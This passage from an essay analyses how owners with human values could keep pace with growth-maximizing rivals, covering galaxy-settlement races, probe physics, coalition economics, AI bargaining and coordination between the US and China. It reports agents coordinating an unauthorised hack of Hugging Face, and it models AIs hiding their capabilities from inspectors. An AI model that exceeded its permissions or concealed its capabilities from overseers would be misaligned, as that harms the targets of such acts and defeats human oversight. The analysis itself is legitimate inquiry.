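A can copy B exactly and take half of the new galaxy, but she would then end up with 0.5 galaxies. If she lets B win most of it, she ends up with 0.59.

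Suppose the race continues for a third galaxy, a fourth and so on, with B always spending everything and A replying in the same way. Her share of each new galaxy falls from 29% to 16%, then 8%, then 4%. She soon has about 0.62 galaxies and stops growing. B always holds most of the newest galaxy and has burned all the earlier ones, much like Hanson's frontier colonists. (A looks only one galaxy ahead here. If she planned further ahead, she might spend more to keep up.)

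B gains on A mainly when there is little left to win compared with what they already hold. If the first contest is for two or more new galaxies instead of one, A's best reply to B is to spend everything she has, and they split the prize equally. This fits Carl Shulman's argument that civilizations with good ends would burn resources early in the race and stop later.

Dai also suggested that matter might be worth more in large amounts, for instance when concentrated in black holes. If value rose with the square of mass, B's 21% lead over A in the third row of the table would make his holdings worth 46% more than hers.

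### Does speed cost much?

All of this assumes that using more resources keeps winning more territory. Greenblatt doubts that, because he thinks reaching near-maximal speed takes few resources. If 1% of each owner's holdings were enough to compete fully for the second galaxy, A and B would each end up with 0.995 galaxies, and B would gain nothing by using up the rest. Greenblatt said he wasn't very confident in this view and hadn't looked into it seriously.

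Dai first replied that the energy needed to go faster rises steeply as a probe approaches the speed of light. Someone objected that the extra speed soon stops being useful. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% of light speed more than triples the energy and, over a billion light-years, cuts the travel time by only about 0.09%, or 900,000 years. But if the first to arrive keeps the whole galaxy, arriving even one year earlier is enough to win it. Small gains in speed therefore matter until neither side can go any faster.

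Physics may impose such a limit. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, calculated how fast probes could go if their owners could turn matter into energy perfectly. If a fraction f of the available mass goes into the probes and the rest into powering them, their speed as a fraction of light speed is

√(1 − f²)

If a tenth of the mass goes into probes, they can reach 99.5% of light speed. At 96% of light speed, the mass of one solar system could send millions of kilograms of probes toward every star in the reachable universe.

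Heat and dust would limit how fast probes could travel. At about 99.66% of light speed, collisions with interstellar gas would heat a one-meter cube to the melting point of iron. A thin one-meter rod could reach 99.995% and arrive over three million years sooner on a journey of a billion light-years. But both sides can copy a better shape, so the speed advantage would go to whichever side has better engineers when the probes leave.

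Sandberg's results support Greenblatt on the resources that speed requires, but they also partly support Dai's answer about sending more colony ships and escorts. When two groups' probes are equally fast, each extra probe adds a chance of winning, because a competitor's probe may fail on the way. Sandberg notes that such a race could use up any amount of resources, but he doesn't think settling space will waste much overall unless groups lose contact before agreeing on ground rules.

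The number of ships worth sending to a galaxy depends on whether latecomers can take it by force. Sandberg assumes they can't, because a defender could destroy the galaxy's resources instead of surrendering them, and an attacker who wanted those resources would lose whatever it used in the attack. A rival that only wants growth might attack anyway to remove a competitor. If a large enough fleet could drive out the first settlers, each side would have a reason to keep adding ships.

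Dai also argued that colonies along the way could join the race. One of his critics expected the frontier to be far ahead by the time the colonies had gathered enough energy. Sandberg cites an estimate that it would take about 40 years to use a new system's resources. That delay would put a colony only about 40 light-years behind the probes that had flown past it, a tiny gap on a journey between galaxies. Its ships could still overtake the probes if they were slightly faster, but not if the probes were already travelling at the maximum possible speed.

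### Leaving later and arriving first

The first group to launch may not be the first to arrive. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources sends probes to a destination 200 light-years away, which they reach in 240 years at 83% of light speed. A poorer group can manage only 55% of light speed, but if it gathers resources from nearby stars before setting out, it can arrive after 214 years. The richer group would have won if it had done the same.

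Waiting for better technology can also help. Over a billion light-years, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it makes the probes faster by about a billionth of light speed. The ten-year limit on waiting in Shulman's example applies only if the probes don't improve during the wait. People who want time to reflect can therefore take it without harm while engineering keeps making the probes faster, but waiting becomes a serious disadvantage once the probes can't get any faster.

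According to Sandberg, if two groups have mature technology, start together and can see each other's plans, the richer one wins, because it can match every probe the other launches with a slightly faster one. Owners who jointly hold 99% of all resources would therefore have little to fear from an open race. A small rival would do better to launch early and in secret, or to put everything into a few very fast probes aimed at targets the owners didn't expect.

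### Evidence from physics and economics

Before anyone launches a probe, physicists could fire fast particles at shielding materials to find the highest speed a probe can survive, and count the larger grains of dust in space more accurately. The number of probes needed to be fairly sure that one arrives grows exponentially with distance and with the density of dangerous dust. If nearly all probes survive at top speed, a few per galaxy are enough and Greenblatt is probably right. If one in a million survives, the outcome depends on how many probes each side can launch, as Dai expects. Engineers would also have to estimate how quickly a new colony can launch its own ships, and whether a small group of settlers can defend a galaxy against a large fleet.

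Economists can study assets on Earth in the same way. For each important AI product, they could record how many months competitors took to match it and how much of the market the first company still had a few years later. They should also track who owns the largest computing sites and who has reserved the next few years of chip production. If competitors keep catching up within months and the leaders' share of computing stays level, the delay in copying causes only a modest, one-time loss. If models stay only a few months apart while one owner's share of computing keeps rising, the short gaps between models will make the situation look safer than it is.

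## Many human owners against rivals with one goal

Owners with human ends can copy every technology soon enough and still fall behind if they can't pool their resources. A system set up to grow has a goal that can be stated in one line, while human owners have many ends, most of them vague. The copying plan also encourages them to put off deciding what their resources are for.

Christiano counts this problem among his eleven possible failures. His example of the 99 groups works only if each group can act as a unit as well as the rival does. If simple, explicit goals make it easier to cooperate, the 1% may form one efficient coalition while the 99% can't form 99 that work equally well.

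The damage depends on how much a coalition gains from being large. If size brings no advantage, many small owners together do as well as one large owner with the same total. The table assumes that a coalition's winnings rise faster than its size. A coalition twice as large wins 2.3 times as much if the gains from size are mild, and four times as much if they are strong.

| Size of each human group | Rival's share, mild gains from size | Rival's share, strong gains from size |
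|---|---|---|
| 1% of all resources | 1% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 9.2% |
| 0.01% | 2.5% | 50% |

People don't all have to unite to prevent this. If one human group holds 10% and everyone else stays in groups of 0.01%, the rival gets only about 1% even with strong gains. But the large group gets 98%, and the people who started with the other 89% end up with less than 1% in total, so most people's ends do badly.

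### Pooling a goal

Two growth maximizers don't automatically want the same thing, since each values only its own expansion. But to join forces, they need to agree on little more than how to divide the shares in a common fund. After that, whichever decision makes the fund grow faster is better for both.

Two philanthropists can set up the same kind of fund, and it will work just as well while they are only accumulating money. Once one of them wants to build a hospital now, or objects to a profitable business that the other finds harmless, they need rules about who decides and what a member can take with her if she leaves.

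AIs might be able to merge more completely. In the 2019 essay *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Wei Dai suggests that they could combine their utility functions, which score each outcome by how much an agent values it. The merged AI would pursue the combined goal, so the original AIs would no longer be in conflict.

Robin Hanson had hoped that people could live off their property like retirees in a foreign country, protected by the laws that AIs used to keep peace among themselves. Dai concludes that merged AIs wouldn't need such laws. Dai also thinks that an AI whose owner can shut it down or change it could not merge with one that nobody can change, presumably because the owner could cancel the deal later. Keeping that control would then make the owner's AI a worse partner.

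Merging may not be easy even for AIs with fixed goals. In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Stefan Torges (2021) argues that bargaining between several AI systems could fail catastrophically, and that aligning the systems isn't enough to address this risk. Before they merge, two AIs have to agree on how much weight each goal gets, and each has to check that the other has disclosed its real goal. Either could try to get more weight for its goal by exaggerating how well it would do alone.

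### Why companies stop growing

Large coalitions could also form without merging their members' goals. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai (2019) starts from the fact that size is an advantage in many industries, because a large company can spread its fixed costs over more sales and a network becomes more useful as more people join.

Monopolies in different industries can also gain by merging, because they stop overcharging each other. Suppose one company makes the only engine for a car and another makes the rest. Production costs are negligible, and 100 − p people buy the car at a price of p thousand dollars. The engine maker maximizes its profit by charging $50,000 for the engine, and the carmaker then maximizes its own by charging $75,000 for the car. They sell 25 cars and earn $1.875 million between them. A merged company would charge $50,000, sell 50 cars and earn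 $2.5 million.

Companies still stop growing at some point, because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number. Employees hide information, pursue their own careers and need watching. Suppose each employee loses 0.1% of her working time for every colleague whose interests differ from hers. A company of n people then gets about as much done as

n × (1 − n/1,000)

people who lose no time. This is highest at 500 employees, who do the work of 250. With 1,000 employees, the company would get nothing done. If the loss per colleague were a hundredth as large, the best size would be 50,000.

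Dai expects a company staffed by AIs that all obey its chief executive to avoid almost all the internal costs that come from differing values. The staff could be copies of one AI. *AGIs as collectives* argues that developers will have strong incentives to copy a useful AI many times and let the copies share what they learn. Dai thinks some countries may put their whole economy under one AI that obeys a leader or a small, close-knit group, and outcompete countries that refuse.

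This argument favors companies with one owner, whatever the owner wants. A philanthropist with a million loyal AIs saves as much on supervision as a growth maximizer does. People who have to share control with others are at a disadvantage. Such competition could therefore concentrate wealth in a few hands without taking it away from human ends. Greenblatt expects something close to this outcome and doesn't find it reassuring.

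Identical copies also have a weakness, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose an adviser has a 1% chance of falling for a certain trick. Among 1,000 independent advisers, about ten would fall for it. If the advisers are perfect copies in the same situation, there is a 99% chance that none do and a 1% chance that all do. If a rival relies on such copies and faces 50 different tricks like this, there is a 39% chance that at least one fools every copy.

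Copies of a model also have no common goal if they obey different owners. Two companies that run the same model can fight over a mine, and a growth maximizer has as much reason to take resources from another growth maximizer as from a philanthropist. The 1% is a single coalition only if its owners have settled such conflicts.

### When people underbid each other

Rivals that still need human work have to pay for it, but competition among people can drive the price down to almost nothing. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* proves this for several identical human groups, any of which can supply what an AI needs. Each group gets only its disagreement payoff, which is what it would have without a deal, however much the AI needs the work. If the AI is a tool, the person who controls it is the one buying the work.

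Suppose two towns can each maintain the power lines of an automated company, and the work is worth 40 to the company's owner. Each town needs 10 to be as well off as it was before AI, and would have 6 without a deal. The argument then runs as follows:

1. If one town asks for 20, the other can win the contract by asking for 19.
2. The first town does better by asking for 18 than by losing the contract.
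3. The same reasoning applies at every price above 6, so the bidding stops only there.

Both towns get 6 and are worse off than before AI. If they refused to underbid each other and negotiated together, they could ask for up to 40, or 20 each. Being different doesn't help them much. If three towns would have 4, 6 and 9 without a deal, the one that wins the contract gets at most 6.

Competition among AIs helps people. If several AIs want to work with the same human partner and only one can, they bid against each other until people receive the full value of their cooperation. An AI that can produce 70% of its output alone would give up as much as 30% of the resources. But this value disappears as AI becomes independent, and Mohseni warns that copies of one model may bargain as a single party. Obedient copies would do so only if their owners had agreed to it.

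People who control something scarce can escape the underbidding. In one of Mohseni's computed examples, 5% of the population controls an input such as computing. This elite stays better off than before AI until the AI can produce more than 92% of its output alone, even if the AI gives no weight to human welfare. When the AI can produce half of its output alone, everyone else is better off than before only if the AI gives human welfare a weight of at least 0.81 out of 1. The results differ because Mohseni assumes that the majority has less bargaining power and loses more in a conflict. If he gives the majority the elite's values for both, it is better off at that stage even when the AI gives human welfare no weight.

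Generosity creates a similar difficulty. Mohseni considers several AIs that all care about people to some degree. Each would rather let another support people, so the ones that care most provide the support, keep less for themselves and grow more slowly. If even one AI with resources cares too little, people's share eventually falls until they are no better off than before AI, and possibly worse off. The same reasoning seems to apply to generous human owners, who would need a common tax or contract to prevent this.

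### Sharing control

Human owners can pool their resources without agreeing on what the resources are for. Suppose three owners could accumulate 400, 240 and 160 units if they worked separately, or 800 in total. A joint company controlled by one of them would accumulate 1,000, but if they shared control, their disputes would use up the extra 200.

They could draw lots for the company. If their chances of winning are 50%, 30% and 20%, in proportion to what they could have earned alone, they would get 500, 300 and 200 units on average. Each of these is a quarter more than the owner could have earned alone.

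The third owner may refuse anyway, since she has an 80% chance of ending up with nothing. If she values resources at the square root of their amount, the lottery is worth 0.2 × √1,000, or about 6.3, to her, and working alone is worth √160, or about 12.6. A better contract would use the lottery only to choose who gives the orders, and divide the 1,000 units into 500, 300 and 200 at the end. She would then get 200 for certain, which is worth about 14.1.

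This contract gives the winner a reason to keep everything. To prevent that, the owners would have to instruct the company's AI, before the draw, to pay out the shares, and make sure the winner can't cancel the instruction.

Equal division is simpler but can drive away the largest contributor. Each owner would get 333 units, but the first would have had 400 by working alone. Division of any kind works for energy and galaxies, which are easy to split, but not for an army or a common defense system, which needs one chain of command.

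Owners could gather resources first and vote on how to use them later, but majority votes can contradict each other. Suppose one owner prefers hospitals to parks and parks to space probes. The second prefers parks to probes and probes to hospitals, and the third prefers probes to hospitals and hospitals to parks. By two votes to one, hospitals beat parks, parks beat probes, and probes beat hospitals. The result depends on who sets the order of the votes. Two owners could also vote to take the third one's money, so a careful owner would want guaranteed shares before agreeing to any vote.

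A trusted third party could enforce these guarantees. The owners might jointly build an AI instructed to uphold the contract over any later order. Each owner would have to inspect the AI, and none could easily correct it if the contract turned out to be badly written. Mohseni notes that a binding institution only moves the question of trust to whoever enforces it.

The owners' AIs could also negotiate for them. A thousand owners form 499,500 pairs, far more than human lawyers could handle in a reasonable time, but AIs might explore all the possible deals in a day. Bargaining would be faster but no more honest, because an obedient AI will bluff if its owner tells it to.

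I think these remedies work fairly well during the accumulation stage, when owners mostly want the same things and can divide the proceeds. They work less well for decisions that can't be divided, such as whether to fight a war or accept a risk to everyone.

### Agents, companies and governments in 2026

AI agents have already shown some ability to organize themselves. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines an incident in which OpenAI agents used a shared message board, without permission, to coordinate a hack of the company Hugging Face over several days. Working together for a few days is much easier than sharing property for centuries, so the incident is only weak evidence that AIs could form a lasting coalition.

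People may also be better at coordinating than they think. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, questions the common view that nobody can coordinate to limit the risks of AI. She points out that four of the people who seem to be giving in to the arms race also say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk to humanity. A group that small could negotiate in person. But the White House accord doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI, so agreement about the danger hasn't yet led to agreement about the pace.

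The United States and China have made a similar start. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed in September to set up talks on advanced AI, with a meeting by November. On November 10, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected them to exchange methods for testing models before release, and that they had agreed on a direct channel for warning each other about serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports his warning that the two countries' interests "will not always coincide". In September, Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

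Six days after Bessent's speech, the US government restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China objected. Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on November 19. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes continuing disputes over chips and export controls. The presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

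So far, the two governments have agreed on measures that barely affect which of them is ahead. A warning channel may well prevent an accident or misunderstanding. To keep pace with a united rival, human owners would need agreements that also bind the side in the lead, and the chip dispute suggests these are much harder to reach.

### Stopping a rival instead of copying it

Christiano points out that a majority may be able to stop a minority instead of copying it, for example by banning a dangerous strategy or taking away what the minority gains from it. This would be especially useful against strategies that owners with human ends don't want to copy, such as burning galaxies for speed.

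Stopping a rival also takes coordination. Suppose each of the 99 human groups has one unit of resources, the rival will destroy a fifth of everyone's holdings, and stopping him takes two units. No group has enough to do this alone, and ten groups sharing the work equally would only break even, because each would contribute 0.2 units to save 0.2. Eleven or more would gain by acting together. That is far fewer than 99, but each group would rather let others do it.

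The majority must also find out whom to stop. Mohseni models people who would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable. If highly capable AIs aren't too common, and each expects to gain more by continuing than it loses by hiding its capability, all of them hide, including the ones that care about people. Suppose continuing is worth 10 to an AI and inspectors catch 40% of those that hide. The AI's expected gain from hiding is then 6, so it hides if it loses less than that by doing so. An owner who expected a ban would have the same reason to order her obedient AI to hide, even if she meant no harm.

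Carlsmith worries more about a majority that succeeds in keeping locusts from taking over. To do so, it might have to limit settlement of space, population growth, technology and weapons, and forbid people to create certain kinds of minds. He compares this to Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him. People who ask for more control usually imagine their favorite version of it, but they may get a totalitarian government, or a monopoly that crushes newcomers and stops learning.

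Such control might not last. The controllers would have to foresee both outside threats and conflicts among themselves, and keep their own values from drifting without stopping all change. Carlsmith still concludes that the best futures probably require a good deal of this control, at least against locusts. He adds that people may need similar controls anyway, to keep sadists from creating suffering or to limit access to technologies that could destroy everything.

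A member of his audience proposed a narrower rule that would allow all values except locust-like ones. Carlsmith agreed that this would make the problem smaller, provided people had first checked all the other ways bad values might win. A ban on values would be hard to enforce, since a half-locust can claim to be an ordinary investor. Prohibiting specific actions, such as burning a galaxy, would require much less knowledge of anyone's motives and leave people freer to disagree.

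### One owner against ten

Researchers could test how much divided ownership slows growth by giving several simulated companies the same AI model and the same starting capital. Some would have one owner, some ten owners who want the same thing, and some ten owners who want different things. The researchers would then let some of the divided companies use a lottery for control, a fixed division of profits or AI negotiators. If these companies grew as fast as the ones with a single owner, the problem Christiano worries about would be fairly small. If they grew more slowly each year, the loss would compound.

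Economists could also test this in real companies as AI replaces employees. On Dai's view, companies whose AIs obey one person should grow well beyond today's largest firms and pull ahead of those with divided control. If they stop at about the usual size, something other than conflicting interests must be limiting them.

The best evidence that rivals can be stopped would be an agreement that made the leading side give up some of its lead. Observers could record whether the United States and China, or the largest AI companies, ever accept such a limit, whether inspectors can verify it, and whether it survives when the other side moves ahead. They should also record whether members can still change the rules or leave, since an agreement that nobody could escape would bring about what Carlsmith fears.
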